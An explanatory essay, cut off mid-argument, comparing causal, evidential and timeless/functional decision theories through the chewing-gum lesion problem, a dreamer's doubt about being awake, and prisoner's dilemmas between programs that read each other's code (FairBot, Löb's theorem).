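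Nozick described problems of this type in his 1969 paper on Newcomb's problem. Philosophers often call this type Solomon's problem, after a version by Allan Gibbard and William Harper in which King Solomon wonders whether to send for another man's wife. Kings who do this are often overthrown, but only because they tend to be uncharismatic kings, whose sneaky bearing provokes revolts. In the best-known version, a gene or lesion causes both smoking and lung cancer. Yudkowsky replaced smoking with chewing gum because smoking really does cause cancer, and people given a logical puzzle often answer from common sense instead of from its premises.

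### Why chewing gum looks deadly

A medical study finds that 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before they are 50, compared with 10% of people who don't. A second study then finds that most chewers have a gene called CGTA, and reports these death rates:

| | Chew gum | Don't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Gene present | 89% die | 99% die |
| Gene absent | 8% die | 11% die |

Chewing lowers the risk by ten percentage points for people with the gene and by three for people without it. In test tubes, the saliva produced by chewing gum kills the bacteria that form the abscesses. The researchers suggest that because the gene makes people vulnerable to abscesses, natural selection has given its carriers a tendency to chew.

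The first study compared two groups that differ in how many carriers they contain. Suppose that 95% of chewers have the gene and only 5% of the others do. The death rate is then 0.95 × 89% + 0.05 × 8%, or about 85%, among chewers, and 0.05 × 99% + 0.95 × 11%, or about 15%, among the rest. Gum looks deadly although it protects both groups, a reversal that statisticians call Simpson's paradox. (The numbers in the two studies don't quite fit together, because no mixture of the rows can put chewers above 89% or the others below 11%. The argument doesn't depend on this.)

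A causal agent who gives herself a 50% chance of having the gene calculates her risk as follows:

Chew: 0.5 × 89% + 0.5 × 8% = 48.5%

Don't chew: 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 11% = 55%

She uses the same 50% in both lines because chewing can't change her genes. If her chance of having the gene is g instead, chewing lowers her risk by 3 + 7g percentage points, so she should chew whatever g is.

An evidential agent uses a different chance of having the gene for each choice, because chewing gum is evidence that she has it. If that chance is 95% when she chews and 5% when she doesn't, she expects a risk of 85% with gum and 15% without, so she avoids gum. A friend who heard that she had started chewing would be right to worry, but chewing would still lower her risk.

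Nozick asked people who take one box in Newcomb's problem how it differs from problems like the chewing-gum one. In both, one option is better whatever the hidden fact is, but choosing it is bad news about that fact. Yudkowsky begins his answer by noting that even a causal agent would resolve early to take one box. The same agent has no reason to bind himself to avoid gum, because doing so would raise his risk without changing his genes. Resolving to take one box would likewise have no effect on a Predictor who only checks nationality.

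### Louie and the two procedures

Yudkowsky next asks how such statistics could last. In a population of causal agents, everyone who had read the second study would chew gum, whether or not they had the gene. Among those readers, chewing would no longer be evidence of the gene, even to an outside observer.

To preserve the correlation, he imagines a world in which humans evolved as evidential reasoners. Some 50,000 years ago, their first statisticians drew tables of death rates on cave walls, and people began avoiding gum to convince themselves that they lacked the gene. This harmed the carriers, until a mutation turned carriers, and only carriers, into decision theorists of another sort. There are now two groups:

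- People without the gene run a procedure E, which outputs "avoid gum".
- People with the gene run a procedure X, which outputs "chew gum".

Louie has the gene and therefore runs X. He knows the statistics and the reason for them.

Another carrier, Mary, works out whether Mary should chew gum, and Norman works out whether Norman should. Their inputs differ, so by the strict definition these are two computations. Yudkowsky treats them as one because replacing each name with "I" makes the questions identical, and he suggests that the match might be provable for sufficiently exact reasoners. MacAskill's calculators were matched by similar relabelling. It works here only if nothing else about Mary or Norman, such as a hatred of mint, affects the answer.

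The graph of Louie's situation has these arrows:

- gene → throat abscess
- gene → Louie's act
- output of E → Louie's act
- output of X → Louie's act
- Louie's act → throat abscess

Yudkowsky doesn't mention the last arrow when he describes his graph, but the table requires it, since gum lowers the risk.

The gene is a gating variable that determines which output, E or X, Louie's act depends on. His act depends on E if he lacks the gene and on X if he carries it. No arrow runs from either output to the gene, so nobody's reasoning affects who carries it.

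Imagine a population of 2,000 in which half have the gene. The table shows how many would die under different outputs of the two procedures:

| | Deaths among 1,000 with the gene | Deaths among 1,000 without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X chews, E avoids gum | 890 | 110 | 1,000 |
| Both avoid gum | 990 | 110 | 1,100 |
| Both chew | 890 | 80 | 970 |

As a TDT agent, Louie chooses between the first two rows. The third row is the best, but it requires E to output "chew gum", and Louie doesn't run E. He has no more control over E-reasoners than over any other class of people who think differently (whether dreamers are such a class is the subject of a later case).

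Yudkowsky argues that Louie visibly contradicts himself if he thinks, "If only I avoided gum, I would probably not have the gene." Louie is imagining that X outputs "avoid gum" in his own head and "chew gum" in the head of every other carrier, which is like expecting one of two working calculators to get a different answer. If he imagines the change consistently, all the carriers avoid gum, so nobody in the population chews and he learns nothing about his genes by avoiding gum. In the second row of the table, 55% of people who avoid gum die, not 11%.

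The contradiction vividly shows what is wrong with the thought, but the argument for chewing doesn't depend on it. If Louie were the only X-reasoner in the world, or if X-reasoners often disagreed, he could imagine abstaining alone without contradiction. He should still chew, because no arrow leads from the output of X to the gene.

Yudkowsky also proposes an experiment in which the abscesses are uncomfortable but not fatal, and each day brings a separate chance of getting one. An E-reasoner expects a great many abscesses if she takes up gum. If somebody persuaded her to chew it for a few months, she would get even fewer than before, because she doesn't have the gene, and her forecast would be wrong. If Louie gave up gum for a few months, he would get more abscesses, as he had predicted. The researchers could only have got their table from an experiment like this, or from a few people who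 acted out of character, because if everyone with the gene chewed gum and nobody else did, two of its four cells would be empty.

### Not knowing which procedure you run

So far Louie has known that he runs X. In Yudkowsky and Soares's smoking version, the agent doesn't know which procedure she runs. A lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal cancer, while only 1% of people without it get the cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to somebody who loves it, and not dying of cancer $1,000,000. The agent can't tell whether she has the lesion, so she doesn't know whether she loves smoking or which of two decision functions produces her choice.

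She gives the lesion a probability p. When she supposes that the smoking-lovers' function outputs "smoke", her own act changes only if that function is hers, so she expects to gain p × $1,000. The probability of the lesion stays at p whichever output she supposes, so she smokes.

The same method works for a version of Louie who gives himself a 50% chance of having the gene. If X outputs "chew gum", his risk is 0.5 × 89% + 0.5 × 11%, or 50%, because if he lacks the gene he runs E and avoids gum. If X outputs "avoid gum", his risk is 55%. If he instead supposed an output for whichever procedure he is running, without saying which it is, he would also count the three-point benefit of chewing in the case where he runs E. He would then get the causal agent's figures of 48.5% for chewing and 55% for avoiding. He should chew on both calculations.

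It is hard to see how Louie could stay ignorant of whether he has the gene, though. If he notices that he is asking what follows from the output of his computation, he can infer that he is not an E-reasoner, since E-reasoners ask a different question. He must then have the gene, so his risk is 89% if he chews gum and 99% if he doesn't. This is terrible news, but he would have had the gene even if he had never examined his reasoning.

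Yudkowsky and Soares agree with the philosopher Ellery Eells that it is contrived to make people choose without knowing their own desires. They add that the smoking problem is unfair to EDT. If an evidential agent lives among other evidential agents, none of them smoke, so smoking can't be correlated with anything. For her beliefs to be accurate, she would have to live among people who decide differently from her, without knowing it. Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem "badly confused" and advise philosophers to drop it.

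The population with two procedures avoids part of this criticism, because the correlation between gum and the gene is real and has an explanation. But the example works only if E-reasoners can't tell that they run E. An E-reasoner who could tell would know she lacked the gene. She would then chew gum to lower her risk from 11% to 8%, and if the other E-reasoners did the same, the correlation would disappear.

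### Correlation without control

EDT and TDT can disagree even when a gene does not fully determine a person's choice. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) gives an example in which 75% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have a smoking gene. Of people with the gene, 80% get cancer, compared with 20% of people without it. Getting cancer is worth −100 to the agent, and smoking is worth 5.

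An agent using EDT reasons that if she smokes, her chance of cancer is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65, for an expected utility of −60. If she doesn't, it is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26, for an expected utility of −26, so she refrains. Under CDT and FDT, the chance of cancer is the same for both options, so smoking is better by 5.

Topper adds that FDT agrees with CDT whenever the agent's own act is the only thing that depends on her decision function. The two theories can also agree when other things depend on it. For example, Mary's and Norman's choices depend on X, as Louie's does, but what they chew doesn't affect his throat. If Louie also cared about the other carriers, a CDT agent in his place would count only the effect of his own gum, while a TDT agent would count a hundred lives in every thousand.

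Yudkowsky and Soares say that when an agent imagines acting differently, EDT keeps too many correlations and CDT keeps too few. The lesion in the smoking problem, unlike a good predictor in Newcomb's problem, contains no model of the agent, and whether she develops cancer doesn't depend on how she reasons. But Yudkowsky and Soares use the same table of probabilities for both problems, changing only the names, so an agent with only that table must treat them alike.

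### The tickle defence

Defenders of EDT reply that a sensible evidential agent would chew gum too. According to Eells, the gene works by giving people a desire to chew, and a person can notice this desire (the "tickle") before she decides. Noticing it gives her evidence that she has the gene. Because the desire screens off her act from her genes, she learns nothing more about them by chewing, and the only remaining consideration is that gum lowers her risk.

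Yudkowsky illustrates this with a gene that makes people like grapes and also makes them burst into flames. Someone who finds that she wants grapes may as well eat them.

People don't always know their own motives, so Eells extended the defence. In the extended "meta-tickle" version, the agent makes a tentative decision, treats it as evidence about herself, and reconsiders, repeating this until her decision stops changing. Yudkowsky points out that nothing guarantees the decision will stop changing.

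Yudkowsky also objects to where the process leads in Newcomb's problem. If a player has already taken her own leaning into account as evidence about box B, her final act is no further evidence, and she may as well take both boxes and collect the extra $1,000. Eells accepted this and concluded that evidential agents take both boxes. Yudkowsky wants a theory that recommends chewing gum and taking one box, and he sees no principled way for EDT to use the defence in one problem and not in the other. TDT provides a reason to treat the problems differently, since the Predictor's forecast depends on the agent's computation and the gene does not. Someone who thinks that taking both boxes is right will not count that conclusion against Eells.

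The defence also assumes that the gene works through desires or beliefs. Neal argues that it could work through the decision rule itself, which is what happens in Louie's population. Eells and the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, both considered this possibility and rejected it:

- Ahmed argued that a realistic lesion would also make people smoke if they had never heard of the statistics. CDT and EDT give those people the same advice, so the lesion can't be working through their choice of theory.
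- Eells argued that rational people all use the correct rule, so a lesion can't affect which rule a rational person uses.

Neal answers Ahmed with a story in which everybody has heard of the statistics. People once believed that smoking and cancer were correlated, which was false at the time, and that smoking was not the cause. They all wanted to smoke, but some refrained because of this belief. Later research found that the correlation had become real, and a trial that randomly assigned people to smoke or not showed that smoking was still not the cause. Smokers and non-smokers have the same beliefs and desires, so the lesion must affect how they decide, and they feel no tickle that could warn them of it. Neal replies to Eells that decades of argument over Newcomb's problem show that many careful people are mistaken about decision theory, whichever side is right.

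In this story, EDT seems to recommend not smoking. Neal thinks people should smoke anyway. He argues that if you noticed that people who make what you consider good decisions get cancer more often than people who make bad ones, you would hardly try to protect yourself by making bad decisions.

The story answers Ahmed well, but an evidential agent could still learn her rule by watching herself deliberate, and that knowledge would serve as a tickle. The tickle defence therefore fails only for agents who can't tell how they decide. Many people may be like this, but it is strange to assume it of an agent who deliberately applies a decision theory.

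Yudkowsky and Soares offer two other problems that they think the tickle defense can't solve. In one, an agent chooses between $1 and $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will hit her brain and reverse her choice, in which case she will need a $1,000 check-up. An evidential agent who believes she almost always takes the $1 will see taking the $100 as a sign that a ray has hit her. She therefore takes the $1, which confirms her belief.

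The other is blackmail. An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who knows the truth, and whom she knows to be honest, sends her a letter if and only if exactly one of these is true:

- she has no termites and will pay the predictor $1,000 on receiving the letter
- she has termites and will not pay

Once an evidential agent has the letter, paying would prove that she has no termites, so she pays. Learning about her own desires wouldn't change her decision, because the letter connects her act to the termites. But paying can't remove termites. If 1% of houses have them, agents who pay lose $10,990 on average, compared with $10,000 for agents who refuse.

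### Wei Dai's evidential version

Wei Dai described his own theory as a kind of evidential TDT. His agent has no causal graph. It provisionally assumes, as if it were an axiom, that its program gives a certain output, then works out what else is likely to be true. It uses mathematical evidence, which distinguishes its reasoning from the reasoning that made E-reasoners give up gum, though the two may sound alike.

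Dai's agent treats the world as a program that calls the agent's own program at certain points. For the gum problem, the world-program could have these steps:

1. Choose at random whether a person has the gene.
2. If she has it, run X and let her act on the output.
3. If she doesn't, run E and let her act on that.
4. Decide whether she dies, using the rates in the second study.

If we suppose that X has a different output, the second step changes and sometimes the fourth does too, but the random choice in the first step stays the same. With a 50% chance of the gene, the average risk is 50% if X outputs "chew gum" and 55% if it outputs "avoid gum". These figures are the same as for the version of Louie who doesn't know which procedure he runs, and Dai's agent also chews.

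The theories can differ on E. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a choice of output affects every program that calls the agent's program on the same input. It also affects programs with different code that always give the same output as the agent's program, and programs that match it only partly, for instance on some inputs. The agent uses what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which he leaves undefined, to judge how strong these connections are.

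Suppose E and X descend from one ancestral procedure and still share most of their code. The agent might then intuitively give E a 30% chance of outputting "chew gum" if X does, and a 10% chance if X doesn't. On average, 101 of every 1,000 people without the gene would die in the first case and 107 in the second. An agent who cared about those people would count six lives per 1,000 as depending on its choice. In Yudkowsky's graph, E and X are separate nodes with no arrow between them, so the agent would count none.

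He could add an arrow, as he did for the fallible Predictor, but he would have to choose its direction. An arrow from X to E would give X-reasoners some control over E-reasoners, but not the reverse. Dai's agent needs no direction, because each output can be evidence about the other, but it relies heavily on the intuition to find the right connections. If the intuition finds connections too readily, the agent will treat the choices of people who merely resemble it as depending on its own. If the intuition misses connections, the agent will ignore reasoners who decide as it does. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a similar evidential version of FDT, and say that it lacks a definition of probabilities conditional on a false statement of logic. X doesn't output "avoid gum", so Louie would need such a definition to work out how likely E is to output "chew gum" given that X does.

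## The dreamer: why a waking reasoner does not decide for a sleeping one

Louie had no control over E-reasoners because they were other people running a different procedure. A dreamer is harder to separate from a waking person. The two can share a brain, a name and most of their memories, and if either asks whether she is awake, she usually concludes that she is. The same reasoning can therefore seem to give the right answer when she is awake and the wrong one when she is dreaming.

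### Rule M

The example comes from Yudkowsky's essay *Against Modest Epistemology* (2017), which is about how far people should trust their own judgement. Modest epistemology, as Yudkowsky uses the term, tells people to put little weight on their own belief that they reason better than others. Its defenders ask anyone who claims to be unusually careful how she differs from a crackpot, who could claim the same. Yudkowsky found no formal statement of the view, so he wrote one himself and called it Rule M. It works roughly like this:

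1. Take something a person believes about herself, such as "I follow Bayes's rule, so I reason better than most people". (Bayes's rule is the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.)
2. Replace it with a much broader belief, "I reason better than most people", which she shares with those who rely only on the Bible or only on the words of Mohammed.
3. Find out how often people who hold the broad belief are mistaken.
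4. Take that average as her own error rate. She may not adjust it for her use of Bayes's rule, because most of the others also think they are exceptions.

Yudkowsky applies Rule M to the first machine superintelligence. Many patients in psychiatric hospitals have believed that they were far more intelligent than any human, and all of them were wrong. Under Rule M, the machine should therefore conclude that it is a psychiatric patient. It remembers engineers building it and training it on data, but a patient could say that she remembers God choosing her. Yudkowsky notes that a real patient would not give anything like the machine's detailed account of itself, but under Rule M this difference doesn't count, because a patient could give such an account.

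He then applies the rule to sleep. Many dreamers do not know that they are dreaming, and some believe they have just woken up. Let Y be the state of not thinking that one is dreaming, which includes both deluded dreamers (Y1) and people who are awake (Y2). Rule M allows a person to take into account that she is in Y, but not that she is in Y2, however different the two feel. Yudkowsky estimates that 67% of the moments in Y are waking ones, so everybody should think there is a 33% chance that they are asleep.

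The 33% seems to come from sleeping eight hours in twenty-four, and it is probably too high, since nobody spends the whole night dreaming that she is awake. If the dreamer did this for two hours and was awake for sixteen, the rule would give 2/18, or 11%, which is still far too much doubt for someone who is awake.

A commenter on the essay objected that hardly anybody holds Rule M. A really modest person would distrust such a sweeping principle and defer to others only on particular kinds of question. This seems right, so the dreamer example refutes modesty as a universal rule but not selective modesty. Yudkowsky practises some selective modesty himself. He became slower to disagree with a colleague after she turned out to be right in a long disagreement about teaching methods.

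The essay argues that a waking person can use evidence that she is awake, even if dreamers could not profit from the same rules. Similarly, a person can use Bayes's rule to find out that she isn't a rock, even though a rock can't use it to find out that it is one. In 2006 Yudkowsky wrote that dreamers don't know they are dreaming, "but when you are awake, you know you are awake", and the essay explains that he meant this to refute what he later called Rule M. The essay never mentions TDT, even in its notes.

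Abram Demski made the connection to TDT ten days later, in *Timeless Modesty?* (2017). He asked whether a TDT agent would have its own reason to be modest, and concluded that it would not. A waking person can see the difference between waking and dreaming. Demski thinks this means the agent does not face a relevantly similar decision in the two states, so it "has no logical control over the dreamer".

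A reasoner could be quite unsure whether she is dreaming and still have a clear answer to whether her conclusion settles what a dreamer concludes, because the first is a question of evidence and the second is a question of control.

### The evidence of being awake

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dreams and Dreaming* distinguishes two doubts in Descartes, one about whether we are ever awake and one about whether we are awake now. Rule M raises only the second, since its 67% figure depends on the assumption that people are awake most of the time.

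Suppose a woman starts from Yudkowsky's figure, which gives odds of 1 to 2 that she is asleep. She then looks around, and what she finds is 1,000 times likelier if she is awake. Bayes's rule multiplies the odds:

1/2 × 1/1,000 = 1/2,000

The probability that she is asleep is now 1/2,001, or about 0.05%. With weaker evidence she would keep more doubt:

| How many times likelier the evidence is if she is awake | Chance that she is asleep |
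|---|---|
| 1 (she learns nothing) | 33.3% |
| 10 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% |

Under Rule M, she stays on the top row forever. The figure of 1,000 is only an illustration, but Lawrence Crocker's *Descartes and Knowing One is Awake* (2019) gives examples of what the evidence might be. A Brahms sonata was playing as he wrote, and he is not a good enough musician to invent it in a dream and last heard it too long ago to reproduce it from memory. He can also recall his last several nights and mornings, which fit with the rest of his life and with the room he is sitting in, whereas his dreams tend to start with nothing leading up to them. He gives no weight to the absence of anything bizarre, because some of his dreams are ordinary.

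Ten independent observations, each twice as likely in waking life as in a dream, would together be 1,024 times as likely. But such observations may not be independent. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel points out that a dream realistic enough to pass one test would probably pass others too, so he thinks people place too much trust in a string of tests.

Wondering whether you are awake can itself be evidence that you are dreaming. Crocker reports that he never seriously wonders about it except in dreams. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay often wonders about it while awake, but estimated that only something over 10% of the times they had tested it were in waking life. Such a person should start from odds of up to nine to one that they are dreaming. Evidence 1,000 times likelier in waking life than in a dream would still reduce the chance from nine to one to about 0.9%.

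### Trying to fly across the campus

A small doubt can change what a person should do without giving her control over anybody. Schwitzgebel, whose essay *1% Skepticism* deals with the practical consequences of such doubts, once worked through an example on his way to the science library. He was 99.7% confident that he was awake. If he was dreaming, though, it would be a pity to walk when he could fly, and in his dreams he manages to fly about half the time. He gave the outcomes these values:

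| | He is dreaming (0.3%) | He is awake (99.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| Leap into the air | +100 if he flies, −0.01 if he doesn't | −0.1 |
| Keep walking | −1 | 0 |

The expected values are:

Leap: 0.003 × 0.5 × 100 − 0.003 × 0.5 × 0.01 − 0.997 × 0.1 ≈ +0.05

Walk: 0.003 × (−1) = −0.003

So he spread his arms and leapt, and stayed on the ground. He would not recommend this to somebody driving a child to school.

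With these values, leaping is better whenever the chance of dreaming is above about 0.2%. At 0.05%, Schwitzgebel should have kept walking. At Rule M's 33%, a leap would be worth about 16.6, so it would be sensible to leap often. A commenter noticed that the failed leap was evidence against dreaming, since a leap almost certainly fails in waking life but fails only half the time in a dream. The failure roughly halves the chance of dreaming, to 0.15%, which is below the threshold, so by his own figures Schwitzgebel had no reason to leap again.

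This calculation doesn't rely on TDT, and a causal agent with the same doubts and preferences would make it too. Schwitzgebel's decision can't affect whether he is asleep, and he doesn't suppose that his leaping makes some other, sleeping Schwitzgebel leap.

### If both verdicts came from one computation

Neither Yudkowsky nor Demski works out what TDT implies for a verdict such as "I am awake". One way is to treat the probability the reasoner gives to being awake as the output, and to minimize its error. The error is the squared difference between her answer and the truth, which is 1 if she is awake and 0 if she is asleep. The odds above can be represented by three moments, two awake and one dreaming.

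| | Waking answer | Dreamer's answer | Total error over the three moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| One computation, which outputs 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1.00 |
| One computation, which outputs 67% | 67% | 67% | 1/9 + 1/9 + 4/9 = 0.67 |
| Dreamer runs something else, waker says 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1.00 |
| Dreamer runs something else, waker says 67% | 67% | 100% | 1/9 + 1/9 + 1 = 1.22 |

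If the same computation gives the answer in all three moments, Rule M is right. The dreamer then concludes whatever the waking woman concludes, so the dreamer's mistake counts against the conclusion "I am certainly awake", and 67% is the best possible answer. If the dreamer runs a different computation, her mistake appears in both of the last two rows whatever the waking woman does. Lowering the waking answer to 67% then makes two correct verdicts worse and does not help the dreamer.

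The case for the last two rows is that most dreamers don't weigh the evidence at all. When the bear in Crocker's dream turned out to be a school friend in football uniform, reading Plato, Crocker found this faintly suspicious but still concluded that he was awake. In *Dreams with Damaged Priors*, Yudkowsky describes a dream in which the *Wall Street Journal* had written about a different Eliezer Yudkowsky, and he wondered whether to send the paper a letter. He realised that a dream is no evidence about a real newspaper, but he never asked how likely such an article had been in the first place, so only part of his usual reasoning was working.

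Even a dreamer who weighed evidence perfectly would not be running the waking woman's computation, because her inputs would be different, like those of the two calculators with different products to work out. Given enough clues, this dreamer would conclude that she was asleep, whatever the waking woman had concluded.

The two verdicts are a single output only if the dreamer reasons the same way and the dream matches waking life in everything that affects the answer. But then the waking woman has no evidence to tell the two states apart, and Bayes's rule would also leave her at 67%.

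### Averaging with somebody who won't

Demski's main subject was disagreement between people, where the same distinction applies. The economist Robin Hanson had long argued with Yudkowsky that people who find they disagree should usually move towards each other. A respectable argument for this is that it can reduce their total error. Suppose Alice is 90% sure of a claim, Bob gives it 10%, and the claim is true. Measured as before, Alice's error is 0.01 and Bob's is 0.81. If both move to 50%, each has an error of 0.25, and the total falls from 0.82 to 0.50. Alice does worse, but someone with an equal chance of being Alice or Bob would prefer that both move.

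If Alice moves to 50% and Bob stays where he is, the total rises to 1.06. According to Demski, TDT could justify Alice's move only if Bob would consider averaging for the same reason she does. Otherwise she is cooperating with a player whose choice doesn't depend on hers. She should treat Bob's opinion as evidence and change her mind only as far as his reliability warrants.

Demski adds that averaging would be a poor policy even for somebody who actually controlled everyone. He imagines a microchip in every brain that can adjust people's beliefs by some general rule but can't remove their biases. Averaging would be better than doing nothing, but a better rule would have the chip estimate how reliable each person is, so that bad judges copied good ones and good judges mostly kept their own views.

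The same is true of sleep. Demski's companion post, *Gears Level & Policy Level*, describes TDT and its successors as, roughly, choosing a policy without knowing which position you will occupy. He stresses that this discards no information, because a policy can prescribe different responses to different evidence. If her waking and sleeping selves had different evidence, somebody who could fix one rule for both would choose "say you are awake if you can follow the sonata, and say you are asleep if the bear is reading Plato" over "always say 67%". Her waking self would still be nearly certain. A sleeping self who could follow the rule would do better too, although most can't.

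### Dreamers who make the same argument

One reader of the essay quoted Yudkowsky's line about knowing that you are awake and added, "I once made that argument in a dream". A dreamer can also claim to be awake and quite unlike dreamers. Hanson had pressed this point in 2006. He accepted that one side of a dispute may be obviously right, but said that people feel obviously right far too often, and asked what justifies the feeling when it is correct.

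The declaration alone is very weak evidence, since both sides make it. Better evidence comes from what else the speaker can do. Another commenter replied to Hanson that a superintelligence can describe its own workings convincingly and perform feats that no patient could. The waking woman can't prove much to anybody else, but she can follow a long piece of music or check her memories of last week.

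TDT doesn't help her here either. A dreamer can also think "Dreamers run a different procedure, so I have no control over them", and she might even be right that waking people reason differently from her, but she is wrong to think she is awake. Somebody who used Demski's argument to convince herself that she was awake would be assuming the answer, so she needs evidence that she is awake before she applies the argument.

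Crocker considers the objection that this evidence is no better, because a dreaming mind would misjudge it too. He compares dreaming to being drunk. A very drunk man may sincerely say that he is only slightly drunk, but an experienced drinker in that state doesn't think he feels no effect. Crocker thinks the gap between his dreams and his waking life is too wide to be missed through an error of that size. This is a good argument for somebody with dreams like his.

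Other people's dreams are harder to tell from waking life. The commenter who often wonders, while awake, about dreaming also reported dreams of mundane tasks, with sensations so vivid that the dreamer took them as proof of being awake. For this person the ratio of 1,000 is much too high. A commenter on *Dreams with Damaged Priors* remembered looking up an unusual word in the *New York Times*, finding one article that defined it, and posting the reference on the discussion page of an online dictionary. A few hours later they realised that they had been asleep. They then ran the search awake, found one article that defined the word, and posted it.

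In that dream, the dreamer decided how to settle a question about a word by the same steps she would have used awake. As with people who are only partly alike, we have to judge the match one decision at a time. A sleeper may share her waking procedure for looking things up but not her waking procedure for telling whether she is awake.

Some sleepers do weigh the odds, at least in sleep paralysis, when people seem to wake but can't move. One commenter saw a burglar going through the closet and asked how likely it was that somebody had silently got past the deadbolt at the same moment that paralysis had struck. They correctly decided the burglar wasn't real. Another heard breaking glass while half awake, reasoned in much the same way, and went back to sleep. In the morning the car had a broken window and the CD player was gone. The second sleeper reasoned sensibly but gave too little weight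 to the sound of the glass.

### Training the dreamer

People who want lucid dreams, in which they know they are dreaming, practise "reality checks" during the day. They read a clock, look away and read it again, because in a dream the time tends to change or be illegible. One of Schwitzgebel's readers proposed a harder test, in which a computer multiplies three random eight-digit numbers and the person then checks the product by hand. No sleeping brain could have calculated the answer so quickly. Schwitzgebel, who had worked on a similar experiment, doubted that this was much better than looking twice at a page, because a dreamer might invent an answer and fail to notice when it changed.

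A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay observed that people who practise these checks while awake already know they are awake. They do the checks to form a habit that they hope will still operate when they are asleep.

This training gives a waking person ordinary causal influence over her dreaming self. She practises at noon, the practice changes her brain, and at night the changed brain checks the clock. An agent who follows causal decision theory and wanted lucid dreams would do the same. The training determines which procedure the sleeper runs, as the gene does for the members of Louie's population. If the training works, the sleeper runs the waking procedure and concludes that she is asleep, which differs from the verdict the procedure gives when she is awake.

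Dreaming can also affect waking reasoning. One of Yudkowsky's readers experimented with lucid dreaming at about sixteen, began to fail reality checks while awake after two or three weeks, and has avoided it since.

Logical control could apply to a different decision, whether to check if she is dreaming. (None of these writers discusses this, so this is an extension of TDT.) Suppose she is about to skip a check because she is obviously awake. If she would reason the same way in a dream, where this would seem just as obvious, then her computation outputs "skip" in both places, and she will never catch a dream. Suppose also that she has twenty waking occasions to check for every one in a dream, that each waking check takes 1 unit of trouble, and that a check in a dream would always succeed and be worth 100 units. If q is the probability that her dreaming decision runs the same computation, she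 should check when 100q is more than 20, which means q is above 20%.

Waking and dreaming, she can share the decision to check the clock even though she doesn't reach the same verdict about whether she is awake, because she decides before she has the evidence that distinguishes the two states. Sharing the decision also requires the dreamer to deliberate. If she checks the clock at night purely from habit, today's decision affects what she does then only by adding practice.

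## Opponents that run a different program

Suppose a TDT agent plays the prisoner's dilemma once, for the same dollar prizes as before, against an opponent whose computation is nothing like its own. Whether the agent should cooperate depends on whether the opponent's move would be different if the agent's move were different.

### Moves that stay fixed

The table shows what the agent wins against three such opponents:

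| Opponent | Agent cooperates | Agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| A rock marked "defect" | $0 | $1 |
| A program that always cooperates | $3 | $5 |
| A CDT agent that cannot read the TDT agent's code | $0 | $1 |

In the TDT agent's graph, no arrow runs from its output to any of these moves, so it defects every time. Cooperating with the CDT agent would only cost the TDT agent a dollar, because a CDT agent defects whatever it expects from the other player. The CDT agent is still the easiest of the three to misjudge, because it wants money as much as the TDT agent does, does similar arithmetic, and will make the same move.

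Defecting against an unconditional cooperator seems mean. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) defends it with a deliberately silly example. A woman with a cold is deciding whether to go out and infect her friends. The virus also has a "choice": it could mutate and put her in hospital, with a small chance of causing an outbreak there, but it almost certainly won't. Formally, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus cooperates, yet nobody would infect their friends to repay it. If the virus could predict what she would do and mutated accordingly, she might have a reason to bargain with it.

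There is an exception, which Soares (2022), in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, describes for agents that follow FDT or a similar theory. Suppose that 10% of opponents are rocks marked "cooperate". The other 90% can predict the agent, and they cooperate only if it would cooperate both with them and with a rock. An agent that cooperates with everyone gets $3 each time. If it defects against rocks, it gets $5 from each rock but only $1 from everyone else, because the others now defect and it does best to defect too. With a share f of rocks, its average is

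5f + (1 − f) = 1 + 4f

At 10% this comes to $1.40, and sparing the rocks is better as long as they make up less than half of the opponents. The rock's move is still fixed, but the agent spares it because other opponents respond to how the agent treats rocks.

### Programs that read each other

An opponent that runs a different program can still base its move on the agent's if it can predict what the agent will do. Game theorists study this with a contest in which each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's source code before it moves. Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a "program equilibrium" if neither player could earn more by submitting a different program.

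The simplest program that can cooperate safely in this contest cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot. Nobody can exploit it, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects, but it also defects against many opponents that run exactly the same computation. As *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, adding a comment to one copy is enough to make the pair defect, although a comment has no effect on how a program runs.

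A more flexible program could simulate its opponent and copy the result. But if the opponent does the same, each simulation contains another, and neither program ever moves. The ε-grounded FairBot in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) avoids this by cooperating immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates how the opponent would play against it and copies that move.

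When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after 1/ε levels on average, or twenty if ε is 5%. The innermost program cooperates, each program above it copies that move, and both players cooperate. The two programs needn't use the same ε. Cooperating with probability ε costs a little against an opponent that always defects, which wins 5ε + (1 − ε) dollars on average, or $1.20 when ε is 5%. The player who submitted that opponent would have done better to submit a grounded FairBot and win $3.

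### FairBot and Löb's theorem

The original FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, instead of running the opponent. It cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. Barasz and colleagues have it search for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, because mathematicians can translate statements about programs into statements about numbers. If those axioms prove only truths, no opponent can exploit FairBot.

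When two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to fit both mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Vladimir Slepnev showed that they cooperate, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

□P means "the axioms prove P". According to Löb's theorem, if the axioms prove □P → P, then they prove P. This is surprising because □P → P says only that P is true if it is provable. Anyone who trusts the axioms would grant that for every P, but the axioms can prove it only when they also prove P.

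His argument uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If L is provable, then P." Assume that the axioms prove □P → P. Then:

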